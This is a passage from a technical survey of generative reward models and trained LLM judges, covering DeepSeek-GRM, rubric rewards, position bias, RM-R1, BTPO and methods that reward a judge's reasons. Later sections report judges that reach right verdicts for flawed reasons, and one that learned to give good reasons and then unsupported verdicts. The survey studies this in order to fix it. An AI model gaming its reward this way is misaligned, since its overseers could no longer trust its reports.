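Developers therefore began to train critics of this kind too. The longer version of the verifier in *Generative Verifiers* writes a step-by-step check before its "Yes" or "No". It learned by imitating checks that another language model had written. Keeping only the checks with the right verdict would not have been enough, because a guess is right half the time, so Zhang and colleagues also gave the model that wrote the checks a correct solution to each problem, which made errors easier to find. The verifier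 never saw these solutions.

One of the paper's examples resembles the loan question. Two streaming services cost $10 a month each, with 20% off for taking both, but the proposed solution applied the discount to $10 instead of $20. A scalar model scored this solution 0.999. The verifier's written check found the missing $10, and its score, averaged over many such checks, was 0.0015. On a set of school mathematics problems, using the verifier to choose among solutions from Gemini 1.0 Pro raised the share solved from 73% to 93.4%. Those problems have long been easy for the best models, but later critics still average over several written judgements.

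Developers can also train a critic on preferences between critiques. They sample several critiques of the same pair of responses and prefer those whose verdict matches the known label over those whose verdict does not. Many then train the critic with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from these preferences without a separate reward model.

### DeepSeek-GRM writes its own principles

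DeepSeek's generative reward model adds written principles, short statements of what a good answer to a particular query should do. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from an experiment in which language models wrote principles and then judged answers by them. On a difficult part of RewardBench, Gemma 2 27B scored 59.1 without principles, 64.0 with its own, and 68.0 with principles that the researchers had selected because they led to correct judgements. GPT-4o gained nothing from its own principles but improved from 76.1 to 77.8 with selected ones. Good principles improved the models' judgements, but the models did not reliably write them.

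DeepSeek-GRM learns to write the principles for judging answers as part of the judgement itself. It reads the query and all the candidate answers, writes the principles, critiques each answer against them and gives each a score from 1 to 10. For a question about a loan, it might write that numerical accuracy matters most and clear explanation comes second. The same format works for one answer, two or many.

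The training method, Self-Principled Critique Tuning, has two stages. In the first, a language model judges each set of answers several times, and the developers discard the judgements that disagree with the known label. They also discard sets that the model judged correctly every time, because these are too easy. For hard sets, they can tell the model which answer is best before it judges. The model then learns to imitate the remaining judgements. When given the hint, the model sometimes reached a verdict without properly critiquing the answers, especially on reasoning tasks, which was one reason for adding the second stage.

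That second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO, with the critic as the policy. A judgement earns +1 if it scores the best answer strictly higher than every other, and −1 otherwise. If there is only one answer, its score must match the label exactly. The reward depends only on the scores, so training reinforces whichever principles and critiques lead to correct ones. Thinking evaluators extend this kind of training to much longer reasoning before each verdict.

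Removing the principles lowered the model's average over four test sets from 69.9 to 67.5. Removing the first training stage, in which the model learned by imitation, lowered it only to 68.7, so most of the model's ability did not depend on that stage.

### Adding up repeated judgements

A critic that samples its text can judge the same answers again and reach a different verdict. DeepSeek-GRM makes use of this by shuffling the answers, judging them several times and adding up each answer's scores. Suppose that four judgements give A and B these scores:

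| Main principle in the judgement | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear explanation | 9 | 3 |
| Helpful layout | 8 | 4 |
| Numerical accuracy | 3 | 8 |
| Correct use of compounding | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 24 | 22 |

A wins by two points. The totals also separate answers more finely than one judgement could, because four scores from 1 to 10 can add up to any whole number from 4 to 40.

A second model, called a meta reward model, can remove weak judgements before the scores are totalled. It is a scalar model that uses the principles and critiques to estimate whether a judgement is correct. DeepSeek-GRM then adds up the scores from only the better-rated half. If the meta reward model correctly rated the last two judgements highest, B would win by 15 to 7.

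The effect of repetition depended strongly on how the critic was trained. All the models compared started from Gemma 2 27B, and the figures are averages over the same four test sets.

| Critic | 1 sample | 8 samples | 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-as-a-judge | 67.0 | 67.6 | – |
| CLoud | 68.5 | 68.8 | – |
| DeepSeek-GRM, first stage only | 67.8 | 69.3 | – |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 67.9 | 70.6 | 71.0 |
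| DeepSeek-GRM with meta reward model | – | 72.0 | 72.8 |

The reinforcement learning stage raised the score from 67.8 to 67.9 with one sample and by 1.3 points with eight. The gain from further samples then shrank quickly. Going from 8 to 32 added 0.4 points, less than the meta reward model added at eight. On RewardBench, a plain vote over 32 samples did about as well as a single judgement from a 671-billion-parameter model trained in a similar way.

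Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek also trained a Bradley–Terry model from the same base on all the compatible data. It averaged 68.6, compared with 69.9 for a single judgement by DeepSeek-GRM with the most likely token chosen at each step. But the Bradley–Terry model did much better on tasks with checkable answers, scoring 66.7 to DeepSeek-GRM's 59.8. Even with 32 samples and the meta reward model, DeepSeek-GRM reached only 63.2 on these tasks. The loan question also has a checkable answer, so writing a critique does not guarantee a better judgement on it.

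### Rubrics and how their criteria combine

DeepSeek-GRM writes new principles each time it judges. A rubric fixes the criteria in advance, so that every answer to a prompt faces the same ones. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the usual way of turning a rubric into a reward:

$$r(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

A language model or a program gives each criterion *c* a score *s*, and the reward is the weighted sum of the scores, with weights *w*. A score can be a yes or no, or a level on a scale with a description of each level. Yes-or-no scores are easy to add up but coarse.

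People can write one rubric for all prompts, as Anthropic did in 2022 with the general principles of Constitutional AI. Experts can write one for a specialised field. More often now, a language model writes a separate rubric for each prompt, since a reinforcement learning run may use tens of thousands of prompts.

The weighted sum lets minor strengths make up for a serious fault. Suppose a rubric for the loan question gives 0.4 for the right balance, 0.3 for showing the working, 0.2 for explaining terms and 0.1 for a clear layout. A could get the balance wrong and still score 0.6 by meeting the other three criteria, while B would score 0.4 for giving the correct figure alone.

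Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, prevent this by marking criteria as essential or additional. Huawei built their system for models that answer questions about images. An answer gets zero reward if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. If the right balance were an essential criterion, A would score 0 and B would keep its 0.4. Several leading language models independently propose criteria for the rubrics, and a further step merges them.

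A badly written rubric can make a judge less accurate than no rubric. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked language models to choose the best answer with and without a rubric written for each query. On RewardBench 2, the accuracy of Qwen3-8B fell from 57.0% to 50.6% when it used its own rubrics. The problem persisted with specialised training. Rubric-ARM, from *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), trains a rubric writer and a judge in turn, but in Yue and colleagues' test its judge scored 62.0% without the rubric and 60.8% with it. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gained only 0.4 points from using rubrics.

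Yue and colleagues found that missing criteria accounted for 34% of Qwen3-8B's failures and misaligned or rigid criteria for 24%. They attribute these failures mainly to the rubric writer seeing only the query. A rubric written without reading answer A may not check whether it used simple interest. DeepSeek-GRM avoids this weakness because it reads the answers before it writes its principles.

One alternative is a reusable guide for each domain, called an evaluation skill. It describes a procedure as well as principles, such as when to put accuracy first or how to handle ties. A language model drafts several guides from 100 labelled cases, and the system keeps the one that leads to the most correct verdicts. This raised Qwen3-8B's score on RewardBench 2 to 70.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 68.3% to 86.8%. The 100 cases came from the same benchmark as the test questions, so some of the gain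 probably reflects that benchmark's conventions, though the guides also transferred to related domains.

### Yes-or-no principles from human feedback

Rubrics can also come from existing written feedback. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used an Nvidia dataset in which up to three annotators had each written a paragraph of feedback on every answer. A language model turned each paragraph into principles that the answer did or did not satisfy, such as "accuracy of information: yes" or "code readability: no", and had to quote the supporting words. The researchers dropped principles that an answer only partly satisfied and kept the others only if all the annotators had raised something similar, which cut the total from 1.2 million to about 100,000. In a small check, the majority of three volunteers agreed with the extracted principle and verdict in 88.9% of cases.

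The reward model then learns to reply "Yes" or "No" when given a prompt, an answer and one principle. Its score is the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". This is the one-word design again, except that the principle can change. The same model can judge loan answer B on accuracy and then on clarity, and it will probably give two very different scores.

The researchers compared this with a Bradley–Terry model trained on preferences between the same answers. They tested both on RM-Bench; JudgeBench, which mostly tests correctness; and their own PrincipleBench, which also covers qualities such as clarity and lack of repetition.

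| Reward model | RM-Bench, overall | RM-Bench, hard | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 78.5 | 64.2 | 68.9 | 89.5 |
| One word, principle chosen for each test category | 83.6 | 80.5 | 76.3 | 91.6 |
| One word, always judging accuracy | 81.9 | 79.6 | 70.9 | – |
| Reasoning before the one-word verdict | 86.2 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 83.8 |

The evaluator in the second row was told which quality to judge in each category, an advantage the Bradley–Terry model lacks. The third row is a fairer comparison because it removes that help. Most of the lead on JudgeBench then disappears, but nearly all of the lead on RM-Bench's hard pairs remains, so asking specifically about accuracy seems to protect against persuasive style. However, the third row scores lower than the Bradley–Terry model on RM-Bench's easy pairs (85.3 versus 89.2), where style points to the right answer.

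Writing out the reasoning improved scores on correctness but lowered them on PrincipleBench. The researchers suggest that critics built on reasoning models give too much weight to correctness and too little to qualities such as repetition. The reasoning version also started from a different, smaller base model, which makes the last row harder to interpret. It took more than 10 seconds per task, while the one-word versions took less than a tenth of a second.

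### When the order of the answers decides

A critic that reads two answers together may prefer one partly because of where it appears, which is called order bias or position bias. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four language models on 1,200 pairs of summaries, showing each pair in both orders and requiring the models to choose one summary. Swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for the steadiest model, GPT-OSS-120b, and in 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

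Training a model to judge does not remove position bias. On JudgeBench, Wang and colleagues found that RewardAnything-8B, a critic that follows written principles, was right 77.1% of the time when the better answer came first and 65.1% when it came second. In the Rubric-ARM experiments, reversing the answers changed the score of RRM-7B, a judge trained to reason before deciding, by 46.2 points on one test of instruction-following. Pan and colleagues note that the bias is strongest when the answers are close in quality, as they often are when they all come from the same policy.

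A sound critique does not guarantee a stable verdict either. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to choose between a machine-learning research design and a version with a planted flaw. Many models picked the sound design when the two were shown in one order and the flawed one when the order was reversed. Another model read the explanations for the correct choices in these cases. It found that Claude Opus 4.6 had identified the planted flaw in 92% of its cases, so its correct choices were not just lucky guesses.

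The simplest remedy for order bias is to judge each pair in both orders and average the results, as GRAM does, but this doubles the number of judgements. A stricter test counts a verdict as correct only if it is right in both orders. Under this test, RewardAnything-8B's score on JudgeBench falls to 62.6%. During training, developers can reward a critic for reaching the same correct verdict in both orders, or randomise the order as Rubric-ARM does. Rubric-ARM's accuracy stayed stable when the researchers reversed the order of the answers.

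Scoring each answer separately removes the effect of answer order, but the order of the items in a rubric can still affect the result. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that reordering the items changed the top-ranked answer in 21% to 38% of cases, even for the least biased judge tested. Shuffling the items helps here as well.

### Right verdicts for poor reasons

Another problem with training on the final verdict alone is that it can reward flawed critiques. A critic that guesses between two answers is right half the time, and reinforcement learning then rewards the critique as well as the verdict. This happens less with hard mathematics problems, where a wrong method rarely produces the right answer.

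*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often critics reach correct verdicts with flawed critiques, by comparing their critiques with human critiques of the same answers. The critique was flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter judge trained to reason. In one example, a critic preferred the better of two answers about the French Revolution because of its structure and described both as factually correct, whereas the human annotator had objected to historical errors in the worse answer. The percentages may be somewhat too high, since a critique can make a valid point that no annotator raised.

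On the loan question, a critic could choose B because it is concise. That verdict would earn full reward, which would make the critic more likely to choose short answers to other questions, even when they are wrong.

Using another language model to grade the critiques worked badly. In a test on 49 examples, GPT-5 mini judged a critique's soundness correctly only 49% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 86% when it instead compared the critique's main points with those of a human critique. Wang and colleagues therefore gave the critic a bonus for matching the human's main points, but only when its verdict was also correct. For pairs without a human critique, they trained a second model to predict the reward and kept updating it as the critic changed.

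A single bonus does not tell the critic what it left out. EnGRICH, from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, produces that information. From 12,000 examples with human critiques, a helper model learns to list the key points that a good critique should cover. It then labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With *m* matched points, *u* missing and *e* incorrect, the quality of a critique is

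$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

For the loan answers, the key points might be that A uses simple interest, that B has the right balance and that B gives no explanation. A critique that includes only the last point scores 0.5. If it also includes the false claim that B's balance is wrong, it scores 0.4, because a false claim lowers the score more than an omission does.

The labels also help when every sampled judgement is wrong and GRPO has no correct one to compare them with. The system shows the critic which points it missed or misstated, without revealing which answer is better, and lets it try again. EnGRICH beat training on verdicts alone on all seven benchmarks, with two base models. The finished critic works without the helper.

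Even a good critique may have little influence on the score that follows it. CLoud's numeric head receives the prompt, the answer and the critique, so it can lower its loss by using length or tone directly. In DeepSeek's tests, CLoud's critiques varied a good deal from sample to sample while its scores hardly moved, which explains why eight samples added only 0.3 points. The head still uses the critiques to some extent, since it mattered whose critiques it was trained on. A rubric ties the reward more closely to the written judgment because the reward is a fixed sum of the verdicts on its criteria, though each verdict can still differ from the explanation written beside it.

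### Arithmetic slips

A critic that writes out its working can still make mistakes. On the loan question, a critic without a calculator might multiply 36 months by 0.5% instead of compounding, which gives 18% growth and the same wrong balance as A. The critique would mention monthly compounding, show a calculation and confidently reject B.

Averaging several critiques helps when most of them get the calculation right. In another example from *Generative Verifiers*, a solution contained a small algebra mistake. One written check correctly identified it, but the average score was still 0.438, so other checks had probably missed it. If most critiques use the same shortcut on the loan question, sampling more of them will only make the wrong verdict look more certain.

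A more reliable remedy is to have a program check the arithmetic instead of the critic. In Huawei's system, a language model extracts the figure from the answer, and a program compares it with the correct value. The language model never sees that value, so it cannot copy it by mistake. Answer A would fail this criterion however good its explanation was, and the language model would judge only what a program cannot check. This method still requires someone to supply the correct value, $2,393.36, in advance.

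## Thinking evaluators: training a judge to reason first

A judge needs no reference answer if it first works out the correct answer itself, such as the balance on a loan. Thinking evaluators learn to do this through reinforcement learning, with the judge as the policy being trained. The judge reads a prompt and two answers, writes out its reasoning and picks a winner. It receives a reward if its pick matches the known label for the pair.

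Suppose a judge evaluates the loan answers eight times. Three times it compounds the interest correctly and picks B, and five times it takes a shortcut and picks A. With a reward of +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one, GRPO gives the right judgements an advantage of about +1.29 and the wrong ones about −0.77. GRPO applies each judgement's advantage to all its tokens, so training makes the correct compounding more likely even though the reward depends only on the verdict.

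DeepSeek-GRM's second training stage uses the same kind of reward, but thinking evaluators usually reason for longer.

### RM-R1 from prompt to verdict

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a full recipe for training such a judge. The prompt first instructs the judge to classify the user's request as "reasoning" or "chat". "Reasoning" covers mathematics, code and anything that needs specialist knowledge or several steps of inference. "Chat" covers open conversation, rewriting, safety questions and general requests for help.

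The loan question is a reasoning task, so RM-R1 first solves it and records its solution. It then evaluates both answers for correctness, completeness and quality of reasoning, quoting or summarising them, and compares them with its own solution. If that solution is $2,393.36, answer A's $2,360 is plainly wrong.

RM-R1 would treat a request for a letter to a landlord as chat. For chat requests, it writes a rubric specific to the request, weights each criterion and justifies the weights. It then compares the two letters under the rubric and picks the better one.

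Training has two stages. In the first, a stronger model such as o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet receives a pair of answers with the preferred one marked, and writes structured reasoning that justifies the choice. RM-R1 learns to imitate about 8,700 of these examples. The second stage is GRPO with the ±1 reward and a KL penalty. The data come from a cleaned part of Skywork's 80,000 preference pairs, 8,000 pairs of code answers and 10,000 pairs of mathematics answers. Chen and colleagues also tried a reward for correct formatting, but it made no significant difference. Some versions of RM-R1 skip the first stage because they start from a model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason.

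Chen and colleagues added the parts of the recipe one at a time to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured its accuracy on RewardBench:

| Training | Reasoning tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| With rubrics | 94.2 | 90.1 |
| With rubrics and sorting by type | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| Full recipe, with imitation first | 95.2 | 91.4 |

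They conclude that reinforcement learning alone is not enough, though it supplied about two thirds of the total gain. The imitation stage also made training steadier. When they trained a 14-billion-parameter model without it, the judge's reasoning kept getting longer, and its reward dropped sharply near the end of the run.

The benefit of reasoning is clearer when RM-R1 is compared with a model trained on the same data to give only the verdict. Averaged over three benchmarks, RM-R1 scored 81.2 and the verdict-only model scored 77.4. The two were almost level on RewardBench, and most of the difference came from RMB, where RM-R1 led by 7.1 points. Accuracy also rose as Chen and colleagues raised the limit on reasoning from 512 tokens to 8,192, though longer reasoning takes more compute per verdict.

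Model size mattered a great deal. The best 32-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 averaged 81.5 on the three benchmarks, ahead of the best scalar model in the comparison, a 70-billion-parameter model that scored 78.8. But the 7-billion-parameter versions scored 73.9 and 69.2, below the 77.5 of an 8-billion-parameter scalar model from Skywork. RM-R1's most striking results were on RM-Bench, where it reached 91.8% in mathematics and 74.1% in code, compared with earlier bests of 73% and 63%. Its overall score there was 83.9, but the 8-billion-parameter scalar model that Skywork trained on its curated pairs scored 92.8, so better data can make up for the lack of written reasoning, at least on this test.

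### J1, Reward Reasoning Models, Think-J and GRAM-R²

J1 and the Reward Reasoning Models (RRM) appeared at about the same time as RM-R1. Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, describe how they differ. RRM reads both answers together and learns from whether it picks the right one, much like RM-R1. J1 has a version that does this too, and a pointwise version that reasons about each answer separately and scores it. The pointwise judge earns its reward if it gives the preferred answer the higher score. On the loan question, it could earn the reward by scoring B at 6 and A at 5, or B at 10 and A at 1.

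RRM and RM-R1 perform about equally well. Wang and colleagues tested both on seven sets of comparisons in their work on natural-language feedback. With 7 billion parameters, RRM averaged 59.0 and RM-R1 averaged 57.6. With 32 billion, they averaged 70.1 and 70.4. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter scalar model from 2024 averaged 68.7, so the smaller thinking judges were again well behind a scalar model of similar size.

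*Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) needs much less data. It started with 10,000 of Skywork's pairs and kept those that a judge got wrong at least once in three attempts. Removing similar prompts and checking the labels left 707 pairs, for which DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model only to imitate these examples raised its RewardBench score from 68.8 to 76.5.

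Huang and colleagues then tried two kinds of reinforcement learning. The online method was GRPO, with a reward for the right verdict, a penalty for bad formatting and a term comparing the judge's stated strength of preference, from 1 to 3, with the label's. In the offline method, a second model was told to write an argument for the wrong answer when the judge was right and for the right answer when the judge was wrong. They then trained the judge on these contrasting arguments through imitation and DPO.

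With about 9,800 training examples, the 32-billion-parameter Think-J scored 90.5 on RewardBench, compared with 86.5 for the model it started from. Its lead over Bradley–Terry models trained on the same data depended on the base model. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Think-J led 85.3 to 77.3. With the Llama model, it led by only 0.2 points overall and trailed by 14 points on reasoning tasks, where a judge that reasons in words can still do worse if its base model reasons badly.

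GRAM-R² belongs in this group because it reasons before judging, though it learns to do so without reinforcement learning. In *GRAM-R2*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) first trained a separate model to read two answers and a preference label and write a justification for the label. They trained it on 40,500 examples with human feedback, then used it to add reasoning to a million labelled pairs. When it produced several justifications for a pair, they chose the one that was likely for that pair but unlikely in general, to filter out stock phrases.

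GRAM-R² learned from the result and went through three rounds of self-training. In each round, it chose the better answer in half a million unlabelled pairs, the other model wrote justifications, and GRAM-R² trained on the enlarged set. Majority votes and a confidence threshold removed doubtful labels. Its 8-billion-parameter version scored 85.7 on RM-Bench. A scalar model trained on the same labelled data, but without the unlabelled pairs, scored 76.0.

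| Judge | Parameters (billions) | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, from a reasoning model | 32 | 90.9 | 83.9 | 78.8 |
| J1 | 8 | 85.7 | 73.4 | – |
| RRM | 32 | – | 73.1 | 75.7 |
| Think-J | 32 | 90.5 | 79.8 | – |
| GRAM-R² | 8 | – | 85.7 | 81.0 |
| GRAM-R² | 3 | – | 83.8 | 80.3 |

These figures come from several papers, so they are only roughly comparable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scores 61.0 on RM-Bench in the RM-R1 paper and 68.9 in the Think-J paper. Still, GRAM-R² shows that a small judge can compete with much larger ones if it learns from enough written reasoning.

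### Why sampled reasoning complicates the likelihood

Rewarding a judge for each correct verdict is simple, but it does not use the Bradley–Terry likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the recorded preferences. That likelihood is harder to use with a thinking judge, because the judge may write different reasoning each time it reads an answer, and its score depends on that reasoning.

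Feng and colleagues start from a judge that reasons about one answer and then gives a probability of "Yes" to a question such as "Is this response good?". Let *p*(*y*, *o*) be that probability for answer *y* after reasoning trace *o*. The probability that the judge prefers the chosen answer *y_c* to the rejected answer *y_r* is then

$$P(y_c \succ y_r) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{o}[p(y_c, o)]}{\mathbb{E}_{o}[p(y_c, o)] + \mathbb{E}_{o}[p(y_r, o)]}$$

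Each expectation is an average over all the reasoning the judge might write about that answer. The formula is Bradley and Terry's original, with this average as the answer's strength.

Suppose the judge writes two traces about each loan answer. One trace about A misses the error and leads to a 0.9 chance of "Yes", and the other finds it and leads to 0.1. The traces about B lead to 0.6 and 0.8. The averages are 0.5 for A and 0.7 for B, so the judge prefers B with probability 0.7 / 1.2, or 58%. Calculating the preference for every pairing of a B trace with an A trace, then averaging the results, gives 65% instead. The usual reinforcement learning objective is how often B gets the higher score, which is 50%. Training on either of the last two quantities therefore optimises something other than the likelihood.

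The standard shortcut of maximising a lower bound from Jensen's inequality also fails here. By that inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so developers can often maximise the latter, which is easier to estimate. But the logarithm of the preference probability is the logarithm of one average minus the logarithm of another. Making the same substitution in the subtracted term can raise the total, so the result is no longer a guaranteed lower bound.

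Feng and colleagues estimate the gradient directly instead, in a method called Bradley–Terry Policy Optimization (BTPO). Writing *p̄* for an average over traces, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\frac{\bar p_r}{\bar p_c + \bar p_r}\,\big(\nabla \log \bar p_c - \nabla \log \bar p_r\big)$$

The fraction is the probability of the wrong preference. It has the same role as 1 − σ(Δ) in the ordinary Bradley–Terry gradient. For each answer, BTPO samples *n* traces and estimates the remaining gradient as

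$$\nabla \log \bar p \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} \omega_i \big[\nabla \log \pi(\text{Yes} \mid y, o_i) + \nabla \log \pi(o_i \mid y)\big], \qquad \omega_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}$$

The first gradient in the brackets changes the score that follows a piece of reasoning, and the second changes which reasoning the judge is likely to write. On the loan pair, the fraction is about 0.42. The trace that missed A's error gets 90% of the weight among A's traces, so it receives most of the downward push. The estimate approaches the true gradient as the number of traces grows. The experiments used four traces per answer. The implementation updates the reasoning with GRPO, using the weights as rewards.

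Feng and colleagues tested BTPO on preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, on instruction-following and on mathematics:

| Base model | Training | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction-following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RM-R1 | 62.7 | 52.2 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO on pairs | 64.7 | 52.2 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BTPO | 70.4 | 61.4 | 85.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 69.2 | 58.7 | 77.2 |
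| Llama 3.2 3B | BTPO without the fraction | 59.1 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | BTPO | 70.5 | 61.4 | 81.6 |

BTPO beat every alternative, but with the Llama model its lead over ordinary Bradley–Terry was only 1.3 to 4.4 points. Without the fraction, BTPO did worse than the ordinary model on all three tests, so the fraction made a larger difference than the reasoning did. Judges trained with GRPO did substantially worse than ordinary Bradley–Terry models here, contrary to the results reported for RM-R1 and Think-J.

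Model size probably explains part of the disagreement, since none of the models in these experiments had more than 8 billion parameters. Most of the GRPO judges also started without examples of good reasoning to imitate. RM-R1 did have such examples, but it was working on unfamiliar data, and fine-tuning it on that data barely helped. Nobody has shown whether BTPO keeps its advantage over GRPO at 32 billion parameters, where thinking judges do best.

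### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

The main objection to this training, also raised against other critics, is that a correct verdict earns the full reward even when the reasons are bad. In the study by Wang and colleagues, a version of RM-R1 gave flawed critiques in 44% of its correct verdicts.

An example that the RM-R1 paper presents as a success shows how hard it is to tell good reasons from plausible ones. Two chatbots list symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A judge trained without the imitation stage picks the longer list because it is comprehensive and well organised. RM-R1 gives accuracy the most weight and picks the other answer, citing untypical symptoms in the longer list, such as vision loss. But sickle-cell disease can damage the retina, so that reason is doubtful even if the verdict is right.

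In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the problem across 19 language models. They took preference data in which human experts had explained their choices, and used GPT-5 to break each explanation into separate, concrete reasons. Each model then judged the same answers and listed its five main reasons. Another language model matched the two lists, pairing each reason with at most one on the other list. The score, called rationale consistency, is the average share of the human reasons that the model also listed.

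Even the best models scored only around 0.4. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini gave about equally accurate verdicts, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. In one case, the user asked for advertisements of up to 100 characters, and both models chose the answer that the experts preferred. o3's rationale was based on the other answer exceeding the limit and leaving out the product's name, while o3-mini's was based on the chosen answer's emojis and its heading, which described the advertisements as under 100 characters.

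The paper calls this "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that phrase usually means that a model pretends to share its developers' aims during training, but these results don't require such a motive. Some unmatched reasons may also be valid, as in the study of flawed critiques. The ranking of models is still fairly reliable, because replacing the model that did the matching hardly changed the scores, and the order stayed similar on creative-writing examples labelled by different people.

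Reinforcement learning on verdicts alone made the judge's reasons worse. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% before training to 62% after. Checking an answer takes many tokens and earns no extra reward if a vague compliment leads to the same verdict.

### Rewarding the reasons as well

The remedy in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* is to multiply the reward for the verdict by a score for the reasons. The score is average precision, a measure borrowed from search engines:

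$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} \times \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k} P_k\, m_k$$

Here *H* is the number of human reasons, *m_k* is 1 if the judge's *k*th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and *P_k* is the share of matches among its first *k* reasons. Suppose the experts' reasons on the loan question were that A uses simple interest, that B has the right balance and that B explains nothing. A judge that lists A's simple interest first, B's brevity (which matches none of the experts' reasons) second and B's correct balance third scores (1 + 2/3) / 3, or 0.56. Listing B's brevity last would raise the score to 0.67. The judge scores 0 if it picks A.

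Multiplication matters because, when only the reasons were rewarded, the judge learned to give good reasons and then a verdict that they did not support. In Wang and colleagues' work on natural-language feedback, giving credit for sound critiques after wrong verdicts also lowered accuracy.

Human explanations are scarce, so other methods use models to supply the standard for the judge's reasoning. The STEP-GRM judge in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* writes a rubric and picks the better answer under each criterion. A second model, the probe, receives only the two answers and a single criterion, and makes its own pick. Training rewards the judge for agreeing with the probe as well as for reaching the right final verdict. If the judge favours B under "clear explanation" only because it has already chosen B as the overall winner, the probe will probably disagree. The judge also learns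 from reference rubrics that are available only during training.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, train a judge to begin by listing the differences between the two answers. The judge labels each difference as material or immaterial, turns the material ones into a rubric, and uses it to judge the answers. For the loan pair, the method of calculating interest would be material and the layout immaterial. When preparing training examples, the researchers hid the answers from the model that wrote the rubrics, so it had to work from the list of differences and could not tailor the criteria to a preferred answer. As in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, the reward multiplies a score for the verdict by a score for how well the reasons match reference evidence.

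RightDiff also counts only as many of the judge's claims as there are reference items. Without that limit, the judge listed 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3, in effect giving itself more chances to match a reference item. The paper also cites R-Align (2026), another method that supervises the correctness of a judge's rationales.

All three methods started with a judge that could already explain its verdicts, and compared training on verdicts alone with training on reasons as well:

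| Work and measure | Before reinforcement learning | Verdicts only | Verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: human reasons found (%) | 25.1 | 21.1 | 37.2 |
| *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*: right verdicts on matched criteria (%) | 58.6 | 54.3 | 65.8 |
| Chen and colleagues: right verdicts without matching evidence (%, lower is better) | 11.5 | 21.6 | 5.1 |

The agreement is impressive, but the last column partly reflects what the judges were trained to do. STEP-GRM and RightDiff also come from overlapping teams that used the same pool of data, and Qwen models helped write the reference evidence for both. The judge from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* improved only from 23.9% to 25.3% on creative writing, which it had not been trained on, although training on verdicts alone lowered the figure to 16.8%.

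Verdicts improved too. With 30 billion parameters, the judge in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* scored 82.0 on JudgeBench with the combined reward and 75.7 with the reward for verdicts alone. In Wang and colleagues' study of natural-language feedback, adding the bonus for sound critiques raised a 7-billion-parameter judge's average over seven test sets from 61.6 to 63.4. (The paper gives the second figure as 64.8, which does not match the scores it lists.)

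### Whether the policies improved

Two of these projects trained policies with both kinds of judge, and in each the judge with supervised reasons produced the better policy. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* tested its policies on Arena-Hard v2, where a language model compares answers to difficult prompts. On creative writing, the policy scored 69.1 when its judge had supervised reasons and 62.0 when its judge had learned from verdicts alone. On the other hard prompts, the scores were 21.2 and 19.1, with overlapping margins of error.

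For their study of natural-language feedback, Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps with each judge, then compared the resulting policies. The one trained with the better-supervised judge won 52.3% of the comparisons and lost 39.4%. Its lead ranged from 23 points when Gemini 3 Pro did the comparing to between 5 and 6 with Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.5. It also wrote shorter answers, so its lead did not come from length.

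STEP-GRM and RightDiff also improved the policies trained on their preferences. Qwen2.5-7B won 51.3% of its comparisons on the original Arena-Hard before training. DPO raised this to 56.6% and 56.4% with preferences from the two judges, and to 55.1% with preferences from a Skywork scalar model. Neither project trained a policy with a version of its judge that had learned from verdicts alone, so these results don't isolate the effect of the better reasons.

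In the two direct comparisons, the supervised judges were also more accurate. The policy learned only from the judges' verdicts, so better reasons could help only by making those verdicts more reliable on new answers. The benefit was largest in a best-of-N test on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems. A single answer from the policy passed 77.1% of the time. When a judge chose among eight answers, the pass rate fell to 75.0% with the judge trained on verdicts alone and rose to 86.0% with the supervised judge.

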